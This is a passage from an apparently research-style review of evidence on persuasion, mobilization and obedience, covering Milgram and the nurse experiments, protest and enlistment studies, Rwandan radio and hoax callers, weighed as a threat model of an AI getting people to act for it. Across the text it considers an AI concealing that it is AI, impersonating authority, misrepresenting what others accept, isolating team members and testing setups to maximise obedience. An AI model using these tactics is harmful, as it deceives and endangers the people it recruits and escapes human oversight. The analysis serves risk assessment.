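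Better conversational ability should help if the AI did worse because it could not handle complicated replies. It would help less if people don't feel obliged to a machine. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but sold 80 percent fewer if they began by saying they were AI. A caller that sounded human and hid that it was AI might avoid this problem, at least until people learned to suspect every caller.

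*Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025) also found that borrowers who spoke with a randomly assigned human bank agent were more likely to clear their debt and less likely to fall behind again. The likeability of the agent's voice affected whether they paid. A modern AI may be able to imitate a likeable voice, but the study does not show whether borrowers would respond to it the same way.

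The evidence on newer systems is mixed, and none of it covers quite the same task. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) reports blind tests of a sales caller built on a large language model. It came close to human callers on the routine parts but was worse at persuasion. The tests scored the quality of calls, not whether customers bought anything. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report a field experiment with 70,000 job applicants, in which those interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12 percent more likely to get an offer. More of them also started the job and stayed in it, so the AI interview does not seem to have put them off the employer. But the applicants already wanted the job, and the AI only had to learn about them.

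In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, a much newer model raised more money than professional canvassers, but it did so by text chat with paid participants who were giving away a bonus. A trial in which a current model phoned people with overdue loans would show whether that advantage holds when the money is their own.

An AI can also get results without talking to people itself. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* describes a Dutch field experiment in which an algorithm, rather than collection staff, decided which borrowers to call. The algorithm used notes the collectors had written. Borrowers repaid more, and the staff made fewer calls. An AI that was bad at persuasion could similarly find the people most likely to agree and send a human to ask them.

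All these experiments concern lawful acts, and most concern acts that society encourages. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign people to receive appeals to join an armed group. Most evidence on acts that risk prison or death comes from records of people who took the risk.

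## Historical records of enlistment, protest and political violence

To learn what makes people go to war or join a revolt, researchers can show soldiers a film and ask whether it made them want to fight, or compare people who kept a promise to do something dangerous with people who backed out. They can also look for a natural experiment, in which an accident such as the shape of the hills exposes some people to a message but not others. It is usually harder to tell what caused what from such evidence than from a randomized experiment.

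### The US Army's films

During the Second World War, the US Army showed recruits *Why We Fight*, a film series produced by the Hollywood director Frank Capra. The War Department expected the films to teach recruits facts that would shape their opinions and so make them more willing to serve. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported the Army's tests of the films in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

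In one test, half of a group of 4,200 men watched a film about the Battle of Britain. All of them filled in an anonymous questionnaire, which the researchers presented as a general opinion survey. The table gives results from the 1949 book, as reported in Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*. The last column is the persuasion rate, here the share of men the film persuaded among those who would not otherwise have given that answer.

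| Answer | Did not see the film | Saw the film | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew why German bombers failed to destroy British planes on the ground | 21% | 78% | 72% |
| Thought that British resistance had prevented an invasion | 48% | 70% | 42% |
| Thought that the bombing was an attempt to conquer England | 43% | 58% | 26% |
| Thought that unconditional surrender was important | 60% | 62% | 5% |
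| Wanted to join the fighting overseas | 38% | 41% | 5% |

Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant. Tests of three other films in the series gave similar results. The men did not dismiss this film as propaganda, since 65 percent called it a true picture of events and another 33 percent thought it essentially true but sometimes one-sided.

Hovland and colleagues wondered whether newsreels had already persuaded most of the men who were open to persuasion, leaving the film little to add. That may be part of the explanation, but 62 percent of the men who had not seen the film did not want to fight overseas, so many remained to be convinced. Fear of death and their families' wishes probably mattered more than anything the men could learn about the Royal Air Force. The study does not rule out a modest effect. Lowery and De Fleur treat 6 points as the threshold for significance,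 so the 3-point gain is compatible with a true gain of up to about 9.

The films might also have worked slowly. The researchers questioned some of the men nine weeks after the screening. According to a summary published by the Social Science Research Council in June 1949, the men had forgotten many of the facts by then, but some changes of opinion had lasted or even grown. The opinions people formed in AI conversations faded over a similar period, though the two studies covered very different topics.

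The study did not measure behavior, so it cannot show an attitude–behavior gap, although people sometimes cite the films as an example of one. The films failed at an earlier step, because they did not change what the men said they wanted. The men also had little choice about what to do next. Most of those in the test said they would rather not fight abroad, but the United States drafted about ten million men during the war, and the Army could send them overseas whether or not they wanted to go.

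### Pay, bonuses and unemployment

The United States stopped drafting people in 1973 and has relied on volunteers since, so economists have a long record of what makes people enlist when they can refuse.

Between 1982 and 1984, the Army ran a randomized experiment, offering different signing bonuses in different parts of the country to well-qualified recruits who took hard-to-fill jobs. *The Enlistment Bonus Experiment* (Polich, Dertouzos and Press, 1986) found that the larger bonuses raised the number of well-qualified recruits by roughly 5 percent. The bonuses had a much bigger effect on which jobs recruits chose and how long they signed up for. Most of the money therefore went to people who would have enlisted anyway.

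Other research compares recruitment across places and years. Its estimates vary, but a 10 percent rise in military pay relative to civilian pay typically brings in around 10 percent more well-qualified recruits. A 10 percent rise in the unemployment rate, such as from 5 percent to 5.5, brings in a few percent more, and a 10 percent increase in advertising perhaps 1 percent more. Recruiters spend more on advertising and bonuses when recruitment is going badly, so unless researchers correct for that, the spending will look less effective than it is.

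The ranking matches the results on vaccination in Sweden, where a payment worked better than nudges. Advertising may still be worth the money, because a large percentage increase in its budget can cost less than a small percentage increase in everyone's pay. The ranking suggests that people enlist largely because soldiering is a job, and that their opinion of the army is only one of the things they weigh.

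Danger makes recruits more expensive to attract. In 2005, during the Iraq War, the Army fell more than 6,000 short of its target of 80,000 recruits. Congress then doubled the maximum signing bonus to $40,000, and the Army met its target the next year. But the Army also relaxed some of its entry standards, so it is unclear how much of the recovery was due to the bonuses.

An AI with money could offer wages too, but it would struggle to bind people to their agreement as an army does. Once a recruit enlists, leaving is a crime, so the army does not have to persuade him again on the day he is most frightened. Someone who agreed to take a serious risk for an AI could back out at any time, unless the AI worked through a government or another organization that could hold him to his promise.

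### From sympathy to a demonstration

On October 29, 1983, the Dutch peace movement held a demonstration in The Hague against the deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The social psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of one Dutch community by telephone before and after it. In a 1987 article, Klandermans and Oegema sorted the people who stayed home by four reasons: they did not sympathize with the movement, no one had tried to mobilize them, they were not motivated to go, or something prevented them from going. The table follows 100 typical residents through the four steps, with rounded figures.

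| Step | Residents remaining | Lost at this step | Share of the previous group that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathized with the movement | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Had heard an appeal to take part | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| Intended to go | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Went | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The sample had little more than 100 people, so the last row represents only about five people who went. The figure is still plausible, because organizers and the press put the crowd at about 550,000, which was also nearly 4 percent of the Dutch population.

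By far the largest loss came between hearing the appeal and intending to go. Winning over all 25 residents who did not sympathize would add only about one marcher, even if the converts were as likely to march as the existing sympathizers. Doubling the share of people who intended to go after hearing an appeal would add four. The petition experiments showed the same distinction between persuasion and mobilization, and here mobilization would have much the larger effect.

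Some people who want a protest to succeed stay home for a reason, not from weakness of will. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, discusses the economist Mancur Olson's argument that such people have little to gain by attending. If the government cancels the missiles, everyone who opposed them benefits, including those who stayed home, and one extra marcher makes almost no difference. Klandermans thinks this explains why people stay away better than it explains why they go. Many who go want to act as members of a group or to express a view, and anger makes both more likely.

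Free riding would matter much less to an AI that needed a particular administrator than to one that needed a crowd, because the administrator knows that nothing happens unless she approves the request. The small share of sympathizers who march is therefore a poor estimate of the share who would do something that only they could do.

Klandermans reports that across 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 6 to 7 percent of people said they had taken part in a lawful demonstration in the past year, 17 to 18 percent said they had boycotted a product, and 25 to 26 percent said they had signed a petition. The easier acts were more common, as Kaiser's cost model predicts, although some people may have misremembered or exaggerated.

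Few studies follow the same people from sympathy to action, because researchers have to find them before the event and again afterwards. Van Laer (2017), in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, did this with about 2,100 potential and actual participants in a Belgian climate march, and found that motives and personal networks mattered at different stages. As Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann (2024) summarize the study in *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants*, anger and a belief that their own actions could make a difference led people to consider protesting, and belonging to organizations or having friends involved then made them willing to go to the march.

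Mercea and colleagues surveyed people in six countries and compared those who had protested, those who would consider it but never had, and those who would not. Several traits distinguished the unwilling from the other two groups but did not distinguish people who had protested from people who only might. Using these traits to predict who would turn up would therefore pick out many people who stay at home. However, the survey questioned people only once, so the traits of protesters may not be what led them to protest. They may have made friends or become more interested in politics as a result of protesting.

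### Freedom Summer

Joining a march in The Hague took a day and a train fare, but volunteering in Mississippi in the summer of 1964 was dangerous from the start. Civil rights organizations recruited volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, to register Black voters and teach there. In June, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers, one of them a volunteer who had just arrived.

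The sociologist Doug McAdam found the application forms for the 1964 Freedom Summer project and compared 720 people who went with 241 who had applied but withdrew. In his 1986 article, he reports that those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. The two groups differed much less in their attitudes. In a passage from a later book, reproduced in *Activism and social linkages* (2017), McAdam writes that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" to the project than the no-shows.

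The forms are unusually good evidence about ties because applicants filled them in before they knew whether they would go, so going to Mississippi cannot have created the friendships they listed. The finding about attitudes is easier to misread. Everyone in the comparison had applied to spend a summer in a dangerous place for a cause, so nearly all of them were already strongly committed, and their attitudes varied too little to explain who went. If McAdam had compared the volunteers with a random sample of students, attitudes would surely have separated the two groups very well. In his own model, conviction disposes people to act and social ties pull them into it.

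Three quarters of the applicants in the comparison followed through. In the Dutch study, only about 40 percent of those who said they would march did so, although marching was far easier and safer. The students had completed an application and knew that other people were expecting them, whereas answering a telephone interviewer takes no commitment. Intentions that people have already put effort into predict action much better than intentions they have just stated in a survey. This is a reason not to apply the average gap between intention and behavior found in surveys to people who have volunteered.

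How ties work is less certain. A friend who is going may make the risk seem more normal, provide company, or make it embarrassing to withdraw. People with many activist friends may also have been committed in ways that an application form did not reveal. *How Strong Are Strong Ties?*, a 2009 article on American protest, found that an invitation from someone close roughly doubled the chance that a better-off person would agree to protest, but made no difference among poorer people. The article's explanation is that a friend can supply the motive but not the means, such as being able to afford a day off work.

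An AI has no shared past with the people it approaches and does not face the danger with them. It might partly overcome this by working through people who do have such ties. Klandermans notes that movements often recruit through existing churches, unions and youth groups, on the assumption that most members already sympathize and that the groups' own channels will reach them. But a leader can refuse or use the campaign for the group's own ends, and involving a whole organization gives many people the chance to ask who is behind the request. A companion chatbot that someone has talked to for years is harder to judge, and McAdam's forms from 1964 provide no evidence about it.

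### Radical opinion and radical action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate attitudes from action in their theory of political violence. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017) describes two pyramids. At the bottom of the opinion pyramid are people with no interest in a cause. Above them are sympathizers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to take part in the violence. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and people who break the law, to terrorists.

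McCauley and Moskalenko draw separate pyramids for opinion and action because people do not move up one by moving up the other. They estimate that about 99 percent of people with radical opinions never act on them. Others act without first holding radical opinions, because they follow a brother or lover into a group, want revenge for a personal injury, or seek excitement and status. They may learn the ideology only afterwards.

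Opinion can have a strong effect on violence even if most radicals never act and some violent people are not radicals. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1,000 are radicals who think violence is justified. Ten of them commit violence, as do five of the other 99,000 residents. Ninety-nine percent of the radicals have done nothing violent, and a third of the violent people are not radicals, yet a radical is about 200 times as likely to be violent as anyone else in the town.

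The 99 percent figure is also rough. It compares anonymous, risk-free polls with the small number of people whom the police identify as violent. Some respondents may be showing off, and some violent people escape notice. Nobody has followed a large group of radicals for years to see what becomes of them. The figure also doesn't measure what happens to people whose opinions have recently changed. Someone whom a chatbot talked into a radical view last week may be less likely to act on it than someone who has held it since childhood.

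Even if new converts acted at the same 1 percent rate, an AI would need about 100 of them for each person who committed a serious crime, and any of the others might tell a friend where the opinion came from. Like recruiting knowing accomplices, this is an inefficient and risky way to get a few particular people to act. These problems are much less of an obstacle to someone who wants violence and does not care who commits it.

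### Hate radio in Rwanda

Rwanda is the main counter-example to the evidence so far, which might suggest that messages alone can't produce serious violence. In 1994, the government, the army and militias organized the killing of more than half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about 100 days. RTLM, a radio station that Hutu extremists had founded the year before, urged its listeners to join in.

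In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimates how much the radio station RTLM increased participation in the Rwandan genocide. Hills can block radio signals, so neighboring villages that were otherwise alike could differ in whether they received RTLM. He compared how many people from each village the courts later prosecuted for taking part, and found more participants in villages with better reception. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the participation, to the station. More than half of its effect on militia violence came indirectly, through nearby villages, which suggests that people mobilized by the broadcasts drew in others.

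The method depends on hills having affected violence only through radio reception. Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for other possible effects of terrain, such as distance from towns and roads, but could not rule out every one. Prosecutions are also an imperfect count of participants, since villagers had to accuse their neighbors and some killers died or fled. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted perpetrators, gives radio a smaller role. In his 2007 article on RTLM, he argues that most of the men joined because other men came to their homes and pressured them, and that many were afraid to refuse.

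The two accounts are closer than they seem. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about 90 percent of the participation would have happened without the station, and much of the participation it did cause spread from person to person. But the station would still account for 51,000 participants, a very large number for one broadcaster, and that effect isn't minor just because the rest of the catastrophe was larger.

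It is less clear that the broadcasts worked by persuasion. RTLM named people and described where they were hiding, which a killer could use without any change of opinion. It also told listeners that the authorities approved of the killing. In most countries, murder is among the riskiest things a person can do, because the killer may go to prison. In Rwanda that spring, the state supported the killers, and a man who refused to kill might be in danger himself. The station was effective where the government had already removed the penalty. The same words from an AI could not be expected to get the same response in a country where the police still arrested murderers.

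### A radio drama that changed behavior but not beliefs

The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck later ran a field experiment with radio in Rwanda, reported in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). For a year, people in randomly chosen communities gathered to listen to a soap opera about two villages in conflict, in which young people speak out against leaders who encourage violence. The other communities listened to a soap opera about health.

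The drama about conflict did little to change what listeners personally believed about the causes of violence and how to prevent it, but it changed their idea of what people around them do and ought to do, on subjects such as marrying into another group, trusting others and speaking up in disagreement. It also changed their behavior. At the end of the year, the researchers gave each group a radio and a set of tapes to share and recorded how its members decided who should look after the radio and tapes. In the health groups, somebody usually suggested leaving them with a local official, and the others quickly agreed. Groups that had followed the drama about conflict argued for longer, and they more often chose to manage the tapes together.

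A survey of personal beliefs would have missed nearly all of this, as well as the vaccine chatbot's effect on Chinese parents. The theory of planned behavior can accommodate it, since the social pressure people feel helps shape their intentions. If people act on what they think others will accept, an AI that misrepresented what others accept could influence them without arguing for anything.

Paluck's design is stronger than a comparison of villages that hills happened to separate, because she assigned the programs herself. But she assigned only a small number of communities, and people listened together and talked about the story, so the discussion may have contributed to the effect as much as the broadcast did. Deciding who keeps a radio also matters far less than the violence the drama was meant to prevent. Still, people in the comparison groups readily handed the decision to an official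 without being threatened or paid.

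## Laboratory and hospital experiments on obedience

In 1961, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began a series of experiments at Yale University to find out how far people will obey an authority who orders them to hurt a stranger. People may do things they oppose when an authority tells them to, and in those cases the gap between attitudes and behavior helps whoever gives the orders.

### Milgram's procedure

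Milgram (1963) describes the first experiment in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. He recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what he said was a study of memory. He paid each of them $4.50 and told them that the money was theirs whatever happened after they arrived.

1. The participant met a second volunteer, who was really an accountant working for Milgram. They drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner". Both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always got that role.
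2. The experimenter, in a gray technician's coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.
3. The participant sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked "XXX".
4. The participant tested the learner on pairs of words. For each wrong answer, he had to give a shock one step stronger than the last. The learner, who received no shocks, deliberately got most answers wrong.
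5. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. The experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer.

If the participant hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four "prods", starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If he still refused, the session ended. The experimenter could not punish him or take back the money.

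In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, all 40 men followed instructions to give another person apparent electric shocks of up to at least 300 volts, and 26 of them (65 percent) continued to 450. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2 percent of people would go to 450 volts.

The students were guessing about strangers, so their mistake does not show that anyone acted against their own attitudes. The participants' reactions are better evidence. Many sweated, trembled or groaned, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. Some called the experiment senseless but kept pressing the switches. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes a later version in which 40 people chose the strength of each shock themselves. They chose an average of under 60 volts, and only one of them went to 450.

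In a version with orders and a learner who protested aloud, 25 of 40 people went to 450 volts. By the persuasion-rate formula, the orders got about 62 percent of those who would not otherwise have gone that far to do so. Milgram ran this version and the one without orders one after the other, so the comparison is not randomized, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The persuasion rate for the Michigan letter that threatened to tell the neighbors was about 12 percent.

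On the compliance scale, giving the shocks is closest to level 5, the knowing breach of a rule or law, since participants believed they were hurting a man who wanted to stop. But the experimenter had removed many of the usual deterrents. He said the shocks would do no permanent damage, and told participants who asked that he was responsible for whatever happened. Participants also had no reason to expect the police to get involved.

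### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran more than 20 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent went to 450 volts. The rate depended heavily on the details of each version.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads out the words and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
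| Learner protests from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Same, in a shabby office with no visible link to Yale | 19 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
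| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

The telephone version of Milgram's experiment is the closest to an order from an AI without a body. Milgram thought that people obeyed partly because refusing to the experimenter's face felt rude, which would explain why refusing by telephone was easier. LaPiere's hotels may have found it easier to refuse guests by letter for the same reason. Some participants on the telephone also gave weaker shocks than instructed and lied about it. An AI that could not watch its helpers would face the same problem.

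In Milgram's experiments, participants obeyed recorded instructions at least as often as live instructions over the telephone, and the small difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The tape recorder was the closest Milgram came to replacing the experimenter with a machine, but participants in both versions had already met the experimenter in person.

Even at the telephone rate, authority would greatly reduce the risk of exposure. If 2 percent of those who refuse report the request, raising the consent rate from 1 percent to the telephone version's 22.5 percent cuts the expected reports from about two per accomplice to one for every 14 or 15 accomplices. The lower report rate is optimistic for the AI, because Milgram's participants had volunteered to help and traveled to a laboratory to do it, while people who receive an unexpected order from a stranger have not.

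In one version of Milgram's experiment, two other teachers, both working for Milgram, refused to continue, and 36 of 40 participants also refused at some point. An AI giving orders to a team would therefore have reason to deal with each member separately. But participants who only read out the words while someone else gave the shocks were the most obedient, and they told Milgram that the responsibility lay with whoever pressed the switch. Dividing a task among several people can make each of them more willing to do their part, even when they all know what the task is for.

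The importance of prestige is less clear. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of moving the experiment out of Yale. In one version, the experimenter left and another apparent volunteer took charge, and 11 of 20 participants still went to 450 volts. A clear order to increase the shocks mattered more. If that is right, an AI might not need an impressive institution behind it, although 20 people are too few to settle the question.

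### Small steps

Each switch was only 15 volts above the one before. A man who had just given 285 volts had no obvious reason to object to 300, and stopping would have implied that he should have stopped earlier. These small steps are a common explanation of Milgram's results, but he never tested their effect directly. None of the versions Haslam and colleagues list asked people to start with a strong shock.

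In the first experiment, nobody stopped during the first 19 steps, when the only thing that changed was the number on the switch. Of the 14 men who eventually refused, 9 gave their last shock at 300 or 315 volts, the two levels at which the learner pounded on the wall. Participants seem to have reconsidered when something new happened, so a series of requests that never produced such a moment might get further. In the petition experiments, an AI that led people through growing commitments did about as well as one using other strategies, though a signature is a small thing to ask for.

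The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's experiment without its most distressing part. In the version he chose, one of these turning points comes at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 79 percent of Milgram's participants who went past that level continued to 450 volts. Burger therefore stopped every session at 150. In his results, published in 2009, 70 percent of participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5 percent in the 1960s. With only 40 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Burger had also told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep the money, which may have lowered the rate.

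In another of Burger's groups, participants first watched a fellow teacher refuse, and 63 percent were still willing to go on. The effect looks much weaker than that of Milgram's rebels, but Burger used one rebel instead of two and stopped at 150 volts.

Polish researchers have since found higher rates of obedience. The Psychologist reports a partial replication by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues in which 90 percent of participants gave the highest shock available. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found the same rate in one group, where 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. They had expected people who taught the learner the answers before testing him to obey less, but the results only partly supported this.

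Those figures are not directly comparable with Milgram's 65 percent, because the sessions ended at a point where most of his participants were also still obeying. The replications are good evidence that people will still start obeying when a researcher tells them to, but we can only infer from Milgram's participants that they would continue to the end.

### Two experiments with nurses

Milgram's participants were in an unfamiliar situation and had nobody to consult. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on hospital nurses, who had training and written rules to rely on.

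A man who called himself Dr. Smith telephoned 22 nurses on duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign the paperwork when he arrived. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of harmless pills in the medicine cabinet, labeled with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The hospital did not allow nurses to take telephone orders from doctors they didn't know, and Astroten was not on the approved list. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give the drug, but an observer stopped them before they reached the patient.

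The researchers had also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would refuse. They were predicting their own behavior, so the results show an attitude–behavior gap in which nurses were more likely to obey the caller than the answers suggested. Someone who relied on the questionnaire would have thought the hospital almost completely safe from such calls.

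According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high. Their act belongs at level 5 because they knowingly broke a safety rule. The others broke the rule about telephone orders but may have misread the label, so they were less aware of the danger. Many of the nurses had followed such orders before. A rule that staff often ignore is easy to break, so some level 5 acts are easier than their place on the scale suggests.

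Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar experiment in 1977, with a very different result. They telephoned 18 nurses and asked them to give a patient an overdose of Valium, a drug they knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 were prepared to give the dose.

Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show which mattered most. A familiar doctor's name should have made the order more convincing, but obedience was far lower. The likelier explanations are knowledge of the drug, the chance to consult colleagues, and any change in nurses' attitudes to doctors over the decade. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, emphasizes the discussion with colleagues. It also cites a 1995 study in which nurses who had refused a doctor's order felt more personal responsibility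 than those who had complied.

Nearly all of Hofling's nurses obeyed orders given by telephone, but fewer than a quarter of Milgram's participants did. Giving drugs on a doctor's instructions is a routine part of nursing, and nothing about the call indicated that this order was different. People may also readily comply with an AI's request if it arrives through the usual channel and resembles ordinary work. The best protection in these experiments was being able to ask a colleague, but this would be weaker in a workplace where people checked unusual orders with the same AI that had issued them.

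### Whether participants believed in the shocks

Gina Perry, a psychologist and writer who worked on *Meta-Milgram*, studied Milgram's archive at Yale for her 2012 book, *Behind the Shock Machine*. She argues that only about half of the participants fully believed the shocks were real, and that two thirds of those disobeyed. On this account, many of the participants who obeyed were playing along with what they thought was a pretense.

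Perry's figures would cut the result roughly in half but not remove it. If a third of the believers went to 450 volts, that is still far more than the 1.2 percent Milgram's students predicted. Given the overall rate of 43.6 percent, about half of the doubters would then have gone to the end as well. Some doubters were probably not certain the shocks were fake, and a person who sees a one in ten chance of killing someone has a good reason to stop.

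Milgram had asked the men in the first experiment to rate how painful the last few shocks were, from 1 to 14, and the average answer was 13.42. That supports his view that most of them believed the shocks were real, though some may have told the interviewer what he seemed to expect. Their distress would be harder to explain if they had known nobody was being hurt.

One way to avoid the problem is to give real shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) describes a method in which pairs of participants take turns following orders and receiving the shocks, so there is no cover story to see through. But the shocks are only mildly painful, and the person receiving them has agreed to take part and will have a turn giving them. The method therefore avoids Perry's objection by testing obedience to a much less serious order.

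Milgram also designed the situation to produce obedience. According to The Psychologist, he used trial and error to look for what he called "the strongest obedience situation". In one early trial, according to Scientific American, the learner made no sound, and almost every participant went to 450 volts. In three other versions, nobody did. Haslam and colleagues add that tape recordings show the experimenter often went beyond the four prods.

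Milgram's 65 percent obedience rate therefore roughly shows what a capable person can achieve after trying many arrangements and keeping the best one. It is a poor guide to how people respond to most orders, but a reasonable warning about an AI that could run thousands of such trials. The AI would still need people to test, and Milgram could test them discreetly because he had a university laboratory.

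### Obedience or a shared purpose

Milgram thought that a person who obeys comes to see himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes, and so stops feeling responsible for what he does. He called this the "agentic state". The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree. In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012) and later work, they argue that Milgram's participants continued because they believed in the experimenter's scientific purpose and wanted to help him achieve it.

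The prods are part of their evidence. In a later analysis of Burger's sessions, people complied less the more a prod sounded like an order, according to The Psychologist. Nobody continued after the fourth prod, which told them they had no choice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had already resisted the first three. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in a 2014 experiment by giving each participant only one kind of prod. Participants chose insulting words to describe a series of groups that were less and less deserving of them. Appeals to science kept people going longer than direct orders did, though the task was much milder than Milgram's.

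Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith had earlier asked students and psychologists to judge how much participants in each of 15 versions of Milgram's experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. More people had obeyed in the versions where the raters expected participants to identify with the experimenter. The raters may have known, or guessed, which versions had produced the most obedience. *Shock Treatment* (2015) describes a restaging in which 14 actors, each playing a character, went through several versions. Again, how far they went depended on whether they identified with the experimenter or the learner. But actors playing characters may not behave like people who think they are hurting someone.

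The new Polish studies can't easily settle this because they, too, take place in laboratories, where obeying an order also means helping science. Participants in the experiment with real shocks gave "for science" as a reason 31 times out of 70.

If people obey whoever seems to be in charge, an AI needs only to appear to have authority. If, as Haslam and Reicher argue, they follow leaders whose purpose they share, the AI also has to offer a purpose they accept, and persuasion could help it do that. Even then, the gap between attitudes and behavior would not protect people. The participants who chose their own shock levels showed that hardly anyone wanted to hurt the learner, yet many people evidently obeyed for a purpose they approved of. An AI could claim to be serving science or public safety whether or not it was.

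### Machines in the experimenter's role

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński (2023) compared people who received orders from a humanoid robot experimenter with people who received them from a human one. According to the news service Science in Poland, the researchers used only ten switches because such studies may no longer go beyond 150 volts. In each group, 90 percent of participants pressed all ten.

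The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It is also unclear whose authority the participants were obeying, because they had come to a university for a scientific study and the people who ran it had put the robot in charge. A robot giving the same orders at someone's door would probably get a different response. The result fits the idea that people treat a machine as having the authority of the institution that uses it. An AI in a hospital or a ministry might acquire authority in the same way.

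The robot did less well at supervising dull work. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) asked people to change the extensions of a long series of files, with either the robot or a human telling them to continue when they slowed down. About 75 percent obeyed the human and 63 percent the robot. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that people supervised by the robot averaged 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 seconds for those supervised by the human, and finished far fewer files. This is ordinary work at level 3. In the shock experiment, a person can press ten switches in a few minutes, before the robot's novelty has worn off, but an hour of tedious work gives him time to notice that the robot can't do much if he stops.

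Unlike a robot, most AI systems are not present in the room, and Milgram's telephone version suggests that this would weaken their orders. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) ran four experiments, with 1,701 participants, on unethical instructions at work. People were less likely to follow the instructions if they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI. The difference also depended on people's age and on how inclined they were to comply in general. The instructions were of the level 5 kind, but refusing was easier than it would be for an employee who needed the supervisor's approval to keep a job. Lower obedience to the AI also doesn't mean that few people obeyed it.

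An AI can also influence people without giving orders. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, let people earn more money by lying about the roll of a die. Some first read advice that encouraged lying, and others read advice that encouraged honesty, written by either a person or an AI. The advice to lie made people more dishonest, and the advice to be honest had no effect, regardless of who wrote it. Telling participants whether the advice came from an AI made no difference either.

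This act was easy, at level 2, with no risk of punishment and a reward for the person who did it. The advice probably worked as an excuse, since people were already tempted to do what it suggested. An excuse is less useful to an AI for getting people to do things they dislike. People's indifference to the source of the advice still contrasts with the loan-renewal calls, which led to far fewer sales when the callers disclosed that they were AI. People may care much more about the source when a request costs them money than when advice gives them permission to take some.

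An AI whose own authority is too weak to make people obey could impersonate a person with more. In the hospital experiment, Dr. Smith was only a voice on the telephone, and hoax callers have used the same method outside experiments.

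## Case reports of obedience to hoax callers and impostors

Between 1994 and 2004, someone telephoned restaurants across the United States, claimed to be a police officer and told managers to detain and strip-search employees. Judge Acree (2009) writes in the Kentucky appeals court decision *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* that the caller succeeded more than 30 times at McDonald's restaurants alone. Press reports put the total, including other businesses, at more than 70 calls in 30 states.

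### Three hours in a Kentucky restaurant

The court case concerned a call to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on April 9, 2004. The caller accused an 18-year-old employee of theft. On his instructions, an assistant manager searched her, took her clothes and kept her in the office for more than three hours, although she protested and asked to leave. The caller also had the assistant manager's fiancé, who did not work there, come in to guard her, and the fiancé sexually assaulted her. He went to prison. The assistant manager, who learned of the assault only later, lost her job and entered a plea to a misdemeanor. Police charged a Florida security guard with making the call, but a jury acquitted him.

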